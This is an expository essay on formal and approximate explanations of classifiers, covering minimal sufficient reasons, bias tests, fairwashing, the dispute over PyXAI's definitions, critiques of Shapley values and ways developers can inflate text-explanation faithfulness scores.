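Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, show how with a classifier for college admissions. It has four yes/no features: good grades ($G$), a pass in the entrance exam ($E$), being male ($M$) and coming from a rich hometown ($R$). $M$ and $R$ are protected, which means that the college should not base decisions on them. The classifier admits an applicant if

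$$(G \wedge E) \vee (G \wedge M) \vee (G \wedge R) .$$

So everyone needs good grades, plus at least one of the other three.

| Applicant | $G$ | $E$ | $M$ | $R$ | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | yes | yes | no | yes | admit | $\{G,E\}$ and $\{G,R\}$ |
| Bob | yes | no | yes | yes | admit | $\{G,M\}$ and $\{G,R\}$ |
| Heather | yes | no | no | yes | admit | $\{G,R\}$ |
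| Nancy | yes | no | no | no | refuse | $\{E,M,R\}$ |

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing one or more protected features and nothing else could reverse it. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. The decision on Lisa is unbiased, because her grades and her pass would get her in regardless of her sex and hometown. The decision on Bob is biased. If he were neither male nor from a rich hometown, he would have the same features as Nancy, whom the classifier refuses. Changing only one of the two would make no difference, because the other would still get him in. An auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would wrongly clear this decision.

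The minimal reasons give the right answer in both cases. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal reasons contains a protected feature. If one reason contains none, like Lisa's $\{G,E\}$, it guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Those other features include all the protected ones, so changing the protected features cannot reverse the decision. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can reverse the decision, the unprotected features together form a sufficient set, and the deletion method can shrink this set to a minimal reason with no protected feature.

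They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some minimal reason for some decision contains a protected feature. Lisa's $\{G,R\}$ therefore proves that this classifier is biased, even though its decision on Lisa is not biased. The proof also shows how to find people whom the bias affects. Since $\{G,R\}$ is minimal, $\{G\}$ is not sufficient, so the classifier must refuse someone with good grades, such as Nancy. If Nancy had a rich hometown, she would satisfy $\{G,R\}$ and get in. She would then have the same features as Heather, so Heather and Nancy differ only in their hometowns and get different decisions.

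This notion of bias is narrow. A classifier that used postcodes as a stand-in for rich hometowns would count as unbiased unless postcode was also protected. Minimal reasons also cover the whole feature space, so the two applicants who prove a classifier biased may be people who could not exist.

### What Lisa learns from one reason

Suppose the college tells Lisa that it admitted her because of her grades and her exam result. A solver can prove that this is true. The reason is also minimal in both senses, since $\{G,E\}$ and $\{G,R\}$ have two features each and no single feature is sufficient. A score based on size would be the same for both. But Lisa cannot tell from $\{G,E\}$ that the classifier uses hometowns.

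The college can arrange this without looking at individual cases by choosing the order in which the deletion method tries to drop features. If the method tries the protected features first, it will drop all of them whenever the decision is unbiased, since the unprotected features are then sufficient. Of the 16 possible applicants, 12 get unbiased decisions: the eight with poor grades and the four with good grades and a pass. Their explanations would all be $\{G\}$ or $\{G,E\}$. The same explanations would be correct for a classifier that required only good grades and a pass. Only applicants with good grades who failed the exam could see a protected feature in their explanations.

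### Fairwashing and a test with law students

Most of the evidence on misleading choices of explanation comes from approximate explanations, which imitate a model instead of proving something about it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined the title word for giving the false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values. They imagined a company that answers complaints of discrimination with a rule list, a readable chain of if-then rules that imitates its model. Many rule lists imitate a model about equally well. The researchers' algorithm, LaundryML, enumerates such lists while keeping this score low:

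$$(1-\beta)\cdot \text{error} + \beta\cdot \text{unfairness} + \lambda K .$$

Here the error is the share of people on whom the list and the model disagree, $K$ is the number of rules, and unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A larger $\beta$ favours lists that look fair.

One of the models was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its gap between men and women was 0.13. Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that made the same prediction for 90.8% of people but had a gap of 0.058. For a model that predicted reoffending, they cut the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list matched the model's predictions for only 74.8% of people. They also tested LaundryML as a way to answer individual complaints, using 2,634 women whom the income model had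 classed as low earners and whose neighbourhood of similar people had a gap above 0.05. For each woman, it found a list that gave the same decision as the model and had no gap in that neighbourhood.

The rule lists for whole groups could look fairer than the random forest only by getting its decisions wrong for some people, because the gap depends only on outputs and a list that agreed with the forest on everyone would have the same gap of 0.13. One method for detecting such errors, reviewed in Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, compares how well a list imitates the model in different subgroups. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) instead measures how much fairness varies among lists that imitate the model about equally well. Hinns and colleagues add that no method eliminates fairwashing in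 general. A minimal sufficient reason cannot contain such errors, so a company that gives only proven reasons cannot fairwash its model in this way.

An explanation can hide a model's use of a prohibited feature without making any errors on real cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value in the data. The model uses the prohibited feature and the explanation uses the permitted one, so their outputs agree for every person in the data. A solver would reject this explanation because it can hold the permitted feature fixed, vary the prohibited one, and find an input where the model's output changes.

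Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations mislead people. They asked 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often ruled out race and gender and favored prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students favored, along with three explanations that imitated the model closely. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one explanation, chosen at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

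| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance. The difference appeared despite a warning that the explanations were only correlational. The study used approximate explanations of a whole model, so it is indirect evidence about proven reasons for single decisions. Still, the students' comments suggest that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, and a college that chooses between $\{G,E\}$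 and $\{G,R\}$ controls that. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, for instance by race, and only one trusted it.

### Giving every reason

If the college listed both of Lisa's reasons, she would see that her hometown could have got her in. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) argue for using all the reasons. Their example is a loan rule that accepts anyone who meets at least one of three conditions: being over 20 and borrowing for education, having a credit score above 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three has three minimal reasons, and someone who sees only the first cannot tell whether the credit score played any role. But Biradar and colleagues also warn that a complete list can be too long to understand.

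The number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Suppose a college has 20 requirements and applicants can meet each one in either of two ways. If an applicant meets every requirement in both ways, any selection of one way per requirement is a minimal reason for admission, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, such reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth's alternative is the complete reason, which is all the minimal reasons for a decision joined by "or". For the applicant above, it is short:

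$$(a_1 \vee b_1) \wedge (a_2 \vee b_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (a_{20} \vee b_{20}) .$$

Lisa's complete reason is $(G \wedge E) \vee (G \wedge R)$, which simplifies to $G \wedge (E \vee R)$. We can recover the individual reasons from it, and can also test the decision for bias without listing them. The decision is biased if the complete reason can still be false after we replace every unprotected condition with "true". Lisa's becomes "true and (true or $R$)", which is always true, so the decision on her is unbiased. Bob's is $G \wedge (M \vee R)$, which becomes $M \vee R$. This can be false, so the decision on him is biased.

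Once a classifier has been compiled into a suitable circuit of "and" and "or" gates, software can compute the complete reason for a decision in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many minimal reasons there are. Wherever the circuit branches on a feature, the algorithm adds the case in which both branches would give that decision, so that the feature doesn't matter. It then removes every condition that the applicant doesn't meet. For example, the classifier $(X \wedge Z) \vee (Y \wedge \neg Z)$ accepts an applicant with all three features. The minimal reasons are $\{X,Z\}$ and $\{X,Y\}$, even though both terms of the formula include $Z$. An older type of algorithm may miss $\{X,Y\}$ and return only $\{X,Z\}$. If $Z$ were protected, an auditor who relied on that output would wrongly conclude that the decision was biased.

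*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) identifies compilation as the bottleneck. It reports one success with a small network that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart in images of 16 by 16 pixels. For one image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 were a minimal reason. The network would call the image a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels showed, so a single reason can convey very little. A circuit that combines all such reasons is useful to software that answers questions about it, but probably not to a person reading it.

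Biradar and colleagues make the full set of reasons easier to read by giving each feature a score. One score counts the reasons that contain the feature, which gives 2 for Lisa's grades, 1 each for her exam and hometown, and 0 for her sex. Another adds up the same reasons but weights each by one divided by its size, and a third uses only the smallest reason that contains the feature. In a test on a model built to hide its use of race from LIME, all three scores ranked race first for more than 84% of defendants, while LIME never ranked it in the top three.

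By Darwiche and Hirth's theorem, a classifier is biased if a protected feature has any score above zero. But we cannot always tell from the scores whether the decision itself is biased. An applicant who has all four features satisfies both the rule $(G \wedge M) \vee (E \wedge R)$ and the rule $(G \wedge E) \vee (M \wedge R)$. Under each rule, every feature appears in exactly one reason, and every reason has two features, so all three scores are the same for both rules. Yet the decision is biased under the first rule, because both reasons contain a protected feature ($M$ or $R$), and unbiased under the second, because the reason $\{G,E\}$ contains none.

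Even the complete reason explains only one decision. An applicant with Lisa's grades, exam result and sex but a poorer hometown has $G \wedge E$ as her complete reason. It contains no protected feature, although the classifier is still biased. To clear a classifier of bias, an auditor would need the complete reasons for all possible applicants. Even those would not determine how the classifier computes its decisions, as we saw with P and Q.

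### Fixing the selection rule in advance

If people can only take in one reason, the college could commit to a rule for choosing it. Biradar and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Audemard and others in which the explainer returns the reason that ranks highest under a stated preference. This prevents the college from choosing case by case, but a fixed rule can hide a protected feature just as well. Dropping protected features first is one such rule, and returning the smallest reason is another. In the loan example, the smallest-reason rule returns the credit score or the bank balance and never the applicant's age. Even trying to drop protected features last does not guarantee that one will appear. Suppose a college admits anyone with work experience, and also anyone who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. For an applicant with all three features, a method that tries to drop the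 exam first, then work experience, then hometown returns work experience alone.

Hinns and colleagues studied counterfactual explanations, which name a specific change that would have reversed a decision, in cases where the provider announces its rule for ranking them only after seeing the candidates. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the rule the provider really uses. In their example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the best of five candidates is "earn €28,000 and be a man", which changes two. A bank that wants to avoid mentioning gender can instead say that it minimises the total distance between the applicant and the counterfactual. After a standard rescaling of the features, the closest candidate is "earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31",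 at a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the candidate that mentions gender. Both rules are respectable, so the announced one raises no suspicion.

They then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider whose explanations avoid sex, relationship and marital status while claiming to minimise the number of changes. An auditor with the provider's code and random seeds found nothing wrong for the first ten people in a census dataset, but could find eight people among the first 100 for whom a better explanation existed under the stated rule. Without the seeds, quality scores were little help, because random variation often outweighed the effect of the restriction. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones.

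Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the rules, seeds and computing budgets for each field beforehand instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They also note that an auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly has confirmed only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other procedures and not disclosed them. Likewise, a proof that $\{G,E\}$ is sufficient doesn't rule out that the provider found other sufficient reasons and left them out.

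An auditor with access to the college's model doesn't have to rely on the reasons the college chooses. She can give a solver two copies of the model and have it search for two applicants with the same unprotected features but different decisions. Heather and Nancy are one such pair. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the classifier is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and argue that a model can pass every standard test of fair outcomes and still reason unfairly. They call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a decision process is fair. P and Q support this claim, because the two programs reach the same decisions in different ways. The claim would be too strong if it were about bias in outputs, which the auditor's solver can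 rule out.

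## A random forest explained by feature values or by its own conditions

An auditor who relies on minimal reasons also relies on the software that computes them. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva tested PyXAI, a free Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees (series of small trees whose scores add up). In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) call the library's explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect "the exact behaviour of the model". This is behavioural faithfulness, because the library translates the trees into a Boolean circuit with the same inputs and outputs and reasons about the circuit.

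Formal researchers had already run this kind of test on Anchors, a popular but less formal explainer that samples a model's outputs and returns a set of features that should fix the prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that when a solver checked these sets on boosted trees, 80.5% were insufficient on a census dataset, 99.7% on a German credit dataset, and only 3% on a dataset of loans.

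Huang and his co-authors checked whether each of PyXAI's explanations was sufficient and, if so, whether it was subset-minimal. They ran the corresponding checks on contrastive explanations and found failures of both kinds. PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They accept that some explanations were insufficient, but say such cases do not look frequent in practice. They call the discrepancies over minimality "numerous" and attribute them to a difference in definitions.

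### A tie in the vote

The insufficient explanations came from tied votes, which the explainer handled incorrectly. According to PyXAI's *Random Forest Explanations*, a forest outputs class 1 only if more than half of its trees vote for it, so a tie gives class 0.

A forest of two trees shows the effect. One tree returns $x_1$ and the other returns $x_2$, so the forest outputs 1 only if both features are 1. An explainer that counts a tie as class 1 would explain the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$" instead. On the input (1,1) it could return $\{x_1\}$, although (1,0) splits the vote and gets class 0. PyXAI's developers called this "clearly a bug" and fixed it in version 1.1.1. They expect such errors to be rarer in larger forests. A tie cannot occur with an odd number of trees.

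### One patient and two definitions

The rest of the dispute is about what an explanation consists of. The definition used so far holds features at their exact values, such as "age = 25". PyXAI instead holds the yes/no conditions that the trees test, such as "age above 5". Its authors illustrate the difference with a forest that decides whether a patient can have a certain medication. $A$ is the patient's age, and $B$ is 1 if the patient has had a certain vaccine. The output is positive if

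$$(A > 5 \wedge A \le 30) \ \vee\ (A > 5 \wedge B = 0) .$$

So the forest rejects patients aged 5 or under, accepts those over 5 and up to 30, and accepts those over 30 only if they are unvaccinated.

For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the only minimal reason over feature values is $A = 25$, which guarantees the output whatever $B$ is. The patient satisfies three conditions: $A > 5$, $A \le 30$ and $B = 0$. Every reason over conditions must include $A > 5$, because the forest would refuse a three-year-old who met the other two. $A > 5$ is not sufficient alone, because the forest refuses a vaccinated 40-year-old. Adding either of the other conditions makes it sufficient, so there are two minimal reasons over conditions.

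| Explanation | Patients it covers |
|---|---|
| $A = 25$ | 25-year-olds, vaccinated or not |
| $A > 5$ and $A \le 30$ | everyone above 5 and up to 30 |
| $A > 5$ and $B = 0$ | every unvaccinated patient above 5 |

The explanation "age = 25" doesn't show whether the forest would treat a 26-year-old or a six-year-old the same way. The PyXAI paper gives the example of a doctor who knows that children should not have this medication. The doctor has no objection to "age = 25", but "age above 5" means that the forest would approve a six-year-old. The paper's conclusion that the doctor should probably withhold the medication doesn't follow, since this patient is not a child. But the doctor has learned that the model breaks a medical rule, which the exact age would not have shown.

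The difference is greater for contrastive explanations. The only one over feature values is $\{A\}$, which means that some change of age would alter the output. It doesn't specify which ages would do so, and a change to 26 would not. The first explanation over conditions is an age of 5 or under, and the second is an age above 30 together with the vaccine. The first is no use to a 25-year-old, but the second could happen.

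The testers counted so many explanations as redundant because their definition differs from PyXAI's. "$A > 5$ and $B = 0$" mentions two features. By the testers' definition, $B$ is unnecessary because fixing $A$ at its value is enough, whereas by PyXAI's definition both conditions are needed. PyXAI's developers object that nobody can judge an algorithm against a specification it doesn't follow. The objection is fair, but the testers' choice is somewhat understandable, because when Audemard and colleagues introduce abductive explanations, they cite the original work by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, which holds features at their values.

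The defence is weaker for two contrastive explanations that the testers called wrong. Audemard and colleagues reply that PyXAI doesn't produce them if the user supplies a domain theory, a list of logical links between conditions (for example, anyone above 30 is also above 20). They call this theory crucial for correct explanations but present it as optional. A user who leaves it out can get an explanation whose conditions no real patient could meet.

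### A threshold that never matters

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva still used feature values in later work. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) explains why a boosted-tree model identifies an iris as the species setosa. The only minimal reason is "petal length = 1.4". Working through the model's six small trees shows that it chooses setosa exactly when the petals are shorter than 2.45 cm. Below that length, setosa scores 0.723 and its closest rival at most 0.641. From 2.45 cm upwards, setosa scores −0.415 and the species versicolor always scores higher. The explanation is correct and minimal, but it omits the 2.45 cm threshold, which we would need to predict whether the model will identify another flower as setosa.

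Still, feature values have a real advantage. They mean the same thing for a forest, a neural network or a table, whereas the conditions depend on which thresholds happen to occur in the trees. In PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons*, a tutorial from June 2026, three trees vote on a loan:

- Tree 1 accepts if income is above 20 (thousand dollars) or the applicant has a permanent job.
- Tree 2 accepts if the applicant has a permanent job or income is above 30.
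- Tree 3 accepts if income is above 30 or above 20.

Together they accept anyone with an income above 20 or a permanent job. No applicant's result depends on the threshold of 30. But for someone with an income of 33 and a permanent job, "income above 30" is a minimal reason, because it is sufficient and consists of a single condition. An applicant given this reason would probably conclude, wrongly, that an income of 28 is too low.

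The tutorial's remedy is the coverage reason, defined as a reason for which no other reason is strictly more general. Here, the coverage reasons are "income above 20" and "permanent job". Several of PyXAI's critics have moved in the same direction. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* is one of their papers, and Marques-Silva noted in the SAT 2026 talk that explanations can use relations other than "equals". The two sides disagree more about what "minimal" should refer to than about what a user needs.

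The size of an explanation depends on the units used, as with pixels and their colour values. The tutorial also explains a credit decision made by a forest of 100 trees that test 1,473 conditions. The coverage reason it finds contains 473 of these conditions, but the same explanation has nine parts when translated back into features, such as "$A_{14}$ at most 5".

Explanations over conditions carry a little information about how the model is built. If we replaced the three loan trees with a single tree that never tests for 30, no output would change, but "income above 30" would disappear from the list of reasons. Coverage reasons don't contain this information. If a threshold never affects anyone's output, an explanation can always extend past it and stay sufficient, so a most general explanation never stops there. The remaining thresholds are those where the output changes, and they are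 the same for any two forests with the same outputs, so the change that helps the applicant also makes it impossible to tell such forests apart by their explanations.

PyXAI can also compute a kind of reason that can differ between some forests with the same outputs. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) introduces "majoritary reasons", which must guarantee the individual votes of more than half of the trees. Consider three trees that return $x$, $y$ and "not $y$". Exactly one of the last two trees votes for class 1, so the first decides, and the forest always outputs $x$. On the input (1,1), $\{x\}$ is the only minimal sufficient reason. But $x$ guarantees only one particular tree's vote, so the majoritary reason is $\{x,y\}$. For a forest of three identical trees that return $x$, which has the same outputs, the majoritary reason is $\{x\}$. PyXAI uses majoritary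 reasons because software can find them in polynomial time. They are also slightly closer to an account of how the forest reached its decision, though under the testers' definition the extra $y$ would be a fault.

### Shapley values and features that occur in no reason

Marques-Silva and Huang have also used minimal reasons as a standard for judging SHAP. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for sharing a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model with $m$ features $F$, let $\phi(S)$ be the average output over all inputs that agree with $\mathbf{v}$ on the features in $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

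$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(\phi(S \cup \{i\}) - \phi(S)\big) .$$

We fix the features one after another, record how much the average output changes when we fix feature $i$, and take the mean of that change over every possible order.

Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024) describes a college that uses a small decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for students of science or the humanities. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the only minimal reason for the prediction of 1 is that she is an honours student.

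| Features fixed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| urban | 5/3 |
| science | 1/2 |
| urban and science | 1/2 |
| any set that includes honours | 1 |

Fixing "honours" first lowers the average by 5/12, and fixing it straight after "urban" lowers it by 2/3. Fixing it straight after "science", or last, raises it by 1/2. The weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

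$$\mathrm{Sv}(\text{honours}) = -\tfrac{5}{36} - \tfrac{4}{36} + \tfrac{3}{36} + \tfrac{6}{36} = 0 .$$

"Urban" gets 1/12 and "science" gets −1/2, although neither affects the prediction for an honours student. "Honours", which alone determines that prediction, gets zero. If we change the model's predictions for arts students without honours from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, "honours" rises to 0.28 and ranks first, even though its predictions for honours students stay the same.

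Milder cases than this example are common. Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In more than 99% of them, a feature that occurs in no minimal reason got a non-zero score. In more than 55%, such a feature outranked one that does occur in a minimal reason, and in 1.9% it ranked first. None of these functions reversed the scores as completely as the college's tree does.

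A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something different from a minimal reason. The three scores divide up the difference of −5/12 between this student's prediction and the average prediction of 17/12, and the score for "honours" is zero because real decreases and increases cancel out. A minimal reason identifies what guarantees the prediction, and there is no obvious reason why the two should agree. I think this reply answers the charge that the scores are wrong, but not the charge that they mislead, because people use them to rank features by importance for a decision.

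Marques-Silva has since traced the fault to the choice of $\phi$, not to Shapley's formula. If $\phi(S)$ is instead 1 when $S$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise, "honours" gets a score of 1 and the other two features get 0. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still cite the usual scores as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

Experiments can partly answer whether scores mislead people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that resembled feature scores. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used,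 so, like P and Q, they matched the outputs in a different way.

In this dispute, "mislead" means "disagree with the function". This definition makes no difference for the college's tree, which checks for honours first and stops. But we could rewrite the tree to check the student's home and subject first and honours last, without changing its predictions. It would then read all three features, while Marques-Silva and Huang would still class two of them as irrelevant. The replacement for $\phi$ has the same limit, since on the input (1,1) it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 1/2 each for both P and Q.

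Marques-Silva applies this standard even to decision trees, whose computation we can read directly. In one tree with five features, a certain input follows a path that tests all five, although features 3 and 5 are sufficient to determine the output. Marques-Silva calls the path 60% redundant and concludes that decision trees need explanations and should not be used as explanations themselves. The shorter set is better for predicting the output, but it leaves out three of the five tests the tree performed, all of which the path records.

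### What certification can establish

The PyXAI bug suggests that formal explainers themselves need to be proved correct. The existing proofs cover monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class. To check whether a set of features is sufficient for such a model, an algorithm needs to test only two inputs, one with all the features outside the set at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If both get class $c$, so does everything in between. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (Hurault and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves algorithms of this kind correct in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) addresses listing many explanations, again for monotonic classifiers. Random forests are not monotonic in general.

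For other models, we can check each answer instead of the whole program. A subset-minimal reason with $k$ features depends on $k+1$ claims. The first $k$ claims are that freeing any one feature, with the others fixed, allows some input to get a different class. Anyone can confirm each of these by running the model on such an input. The remaining claim is that every input matching the full set gets the same class. Running the model cannot confirm this, so we have to trust the solver or have it produce a certificate, a proof that a simpler program can check.

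Explainers for tree ensembles often use MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many weighted constraints as they can. Trusting these solvers without checking their results would be unwise. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* (2026) reports that 100 hours of tests with automatically generated problems exposed previously unknown failures in almost all of 43 solvers from recent competitions, and in three solvers that produce certificates. Some solvers crashed, and others returned incorrect bounds.

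A certificate also applies only to the model that the solver received. XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, adds a starting value to the trees' scores in every prediction, and versions after 1.7.3 store this value differently. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, the library produced incorrect predictions and explanations for models from these newer versions until PyXAI 2.0.0 fixed the problem. Even a flawless solver would have proved theorems about a model with the wrong starting value. Comparing the predictions of the original XGBoost model and PyXAI's version of it on a few thousand inputs would probably have revealed the error.

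Certification also can't settle which definition to use. We could certify one explainer that returns "$A = 25$" for the patient and another that returns "$A > 5$ and $B = 0$", and each would still fail the test set by the other's definition. A certified proof that $\{x_2\}$ is sufficient for program P on the input (1,1) would not show which feature P read.

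## Text classifiers whose faithfulness scores rose while the explanations stayed the same

Solvers cannot yet certify explanations for the large networks that classify text, so researchers usually score these explanations instead. Each explanation is a handful of words highlighted in the text. The best-known scores, from the 2019 benchmark ERASER, compare the model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the highlighted words alone and on the text without them.

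Let $x$ be the text, $\hat{y}$ the label that the model predicts for it, $e$ the highlighted words and $x \setminus e$ the remaining ones. Write $f(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ for the model's confidence in $\hat{y}$ on a given input. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define the scores so that higher is better for both:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid e) - f(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus e) .$$

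(ERASER gives sufficiency the opposite sign.) A high sufficiency score guarantees much less than a sufficient set does, because it measures the effect of only one change to the other words, deleting them all.

In their example, a model is 0.7 confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If its confidence on the highlighted words alone is 0.6, sufficiency is −0.1, and the two scores add up to 0.2.

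The total has an odd property. When we add the two formulas, the confidence on the full review cancels:

$$\text{sufficiency} + \text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid e) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus e) .$$

So the total depends only on how the model treats two fragments that nobody would submit as a review. These fragments are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the data the model is meant for. If the model's confidence drops on one of them, the missing words may have been important, or the model may handle broken text badly.

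### A wrapper that recognises fragments

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise both scores without changing the explanations. They trained a second network, the case detector, to tell whether an input is a full text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without them. For fragments, the detector also predicts the label the model gave the full text. A wrapper around the two networks passes full texts to the original model. If it receives only the highlighted words, it reports a confidence of 1 in that label, and if it receives the text without them, it reports 0. For the review above, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7 and sufficiency to 0.3. The total is 1, the highest possible, although the prediction and the highlighted words are unchanged.

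They tested this on several ERASER datasets, including Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). The classifiers and detectors were versions of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks. Each explanation was the 10% of words ranked highest by the model's attention weights, integrated gradients or LIME.

| Dataset | Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Total, original | Total, wrapped |
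|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Movies | integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ | attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The classifiers' F1 score, a measure of how well they predict, stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness. On Movies, the original model's confidence still averaged 77.7% after the highlighted words were removed, so the wrapper could lower that figure substantially. Where the total stayed below 1, it was mainly because the detector sometimes misclassified its input.

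Hsia and colleagues also highlighted words at random. With the wrapper, random words had a total of 0.77, higher than any method in the table had without it. The paper prints identical figures for random words on both datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. But on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, random words also scored higher with the wrapper (0.47) than any method did without it (at most 0.11).

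Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, are more optimistic about the scores. They asked why anyone uses LIME or SHAP if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure an explanation's quality, since a program can search directly for the explanation that scores best. Their search ranks the words of a sentence one at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On short film reviews, its explanations had an average total score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for random rankings. Zhou and Shah also worried about Goodhart's law, but the new explanations did well on other tests too, and they found no strong evidence that the search had exploited quirks of the model.

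The two results are compatible because Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and changed the explanation, while Hsia and colleagues kept the explanation and changed the model. The scores may well be useful for comparing explanations of a model whose developer never thought about the scores. They are no use for comparing models whose developers want to score well, which is what a leaderboard does.

### Explanations that carry the label

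One remedy is to score explanations without using the model being explained. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the true label from randomly masked inputs, so partial inputs are normal for it. An explanation's score is how well EVAL-X predicts the label from the highlighted features alone.

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to catch label encoding, in which the choice of features reveals the label even though the features themselves carry little information about it. For example, an explainer could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. They found a system that had learned to do this with handwritten digits and named the digit with 96% accuracy from a single highlighted pixel. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, close to the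 10% expected from random guessing.

Hsia and colleagues gamed EVAL-X by encoding the predicted label in words from which EVAL-X can predict it. Their simplest method uses only the classifier's prediction and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of training reviews with that label. With ten words, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, and with a hundred it reached 92.4%, close to the classifier's own 92.5%. Another method, which also uses only the classifier's prediction, queries EVAL-X to find any single word that makes it output the predicted label. Developers without access to EVAL-X can train their own copies and have them vote, which passed the test with explanations of 50 words or more.

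*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding precisely. Suppose an explainer selects the features $v$, which have the values $a$, and let $E_v$ record whether the explainer selects exactly those features. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once we know that $\mathbf{x}_v = a$. We can then learn something about the label from the explainer's choice of features that we can't learn from their values alone.

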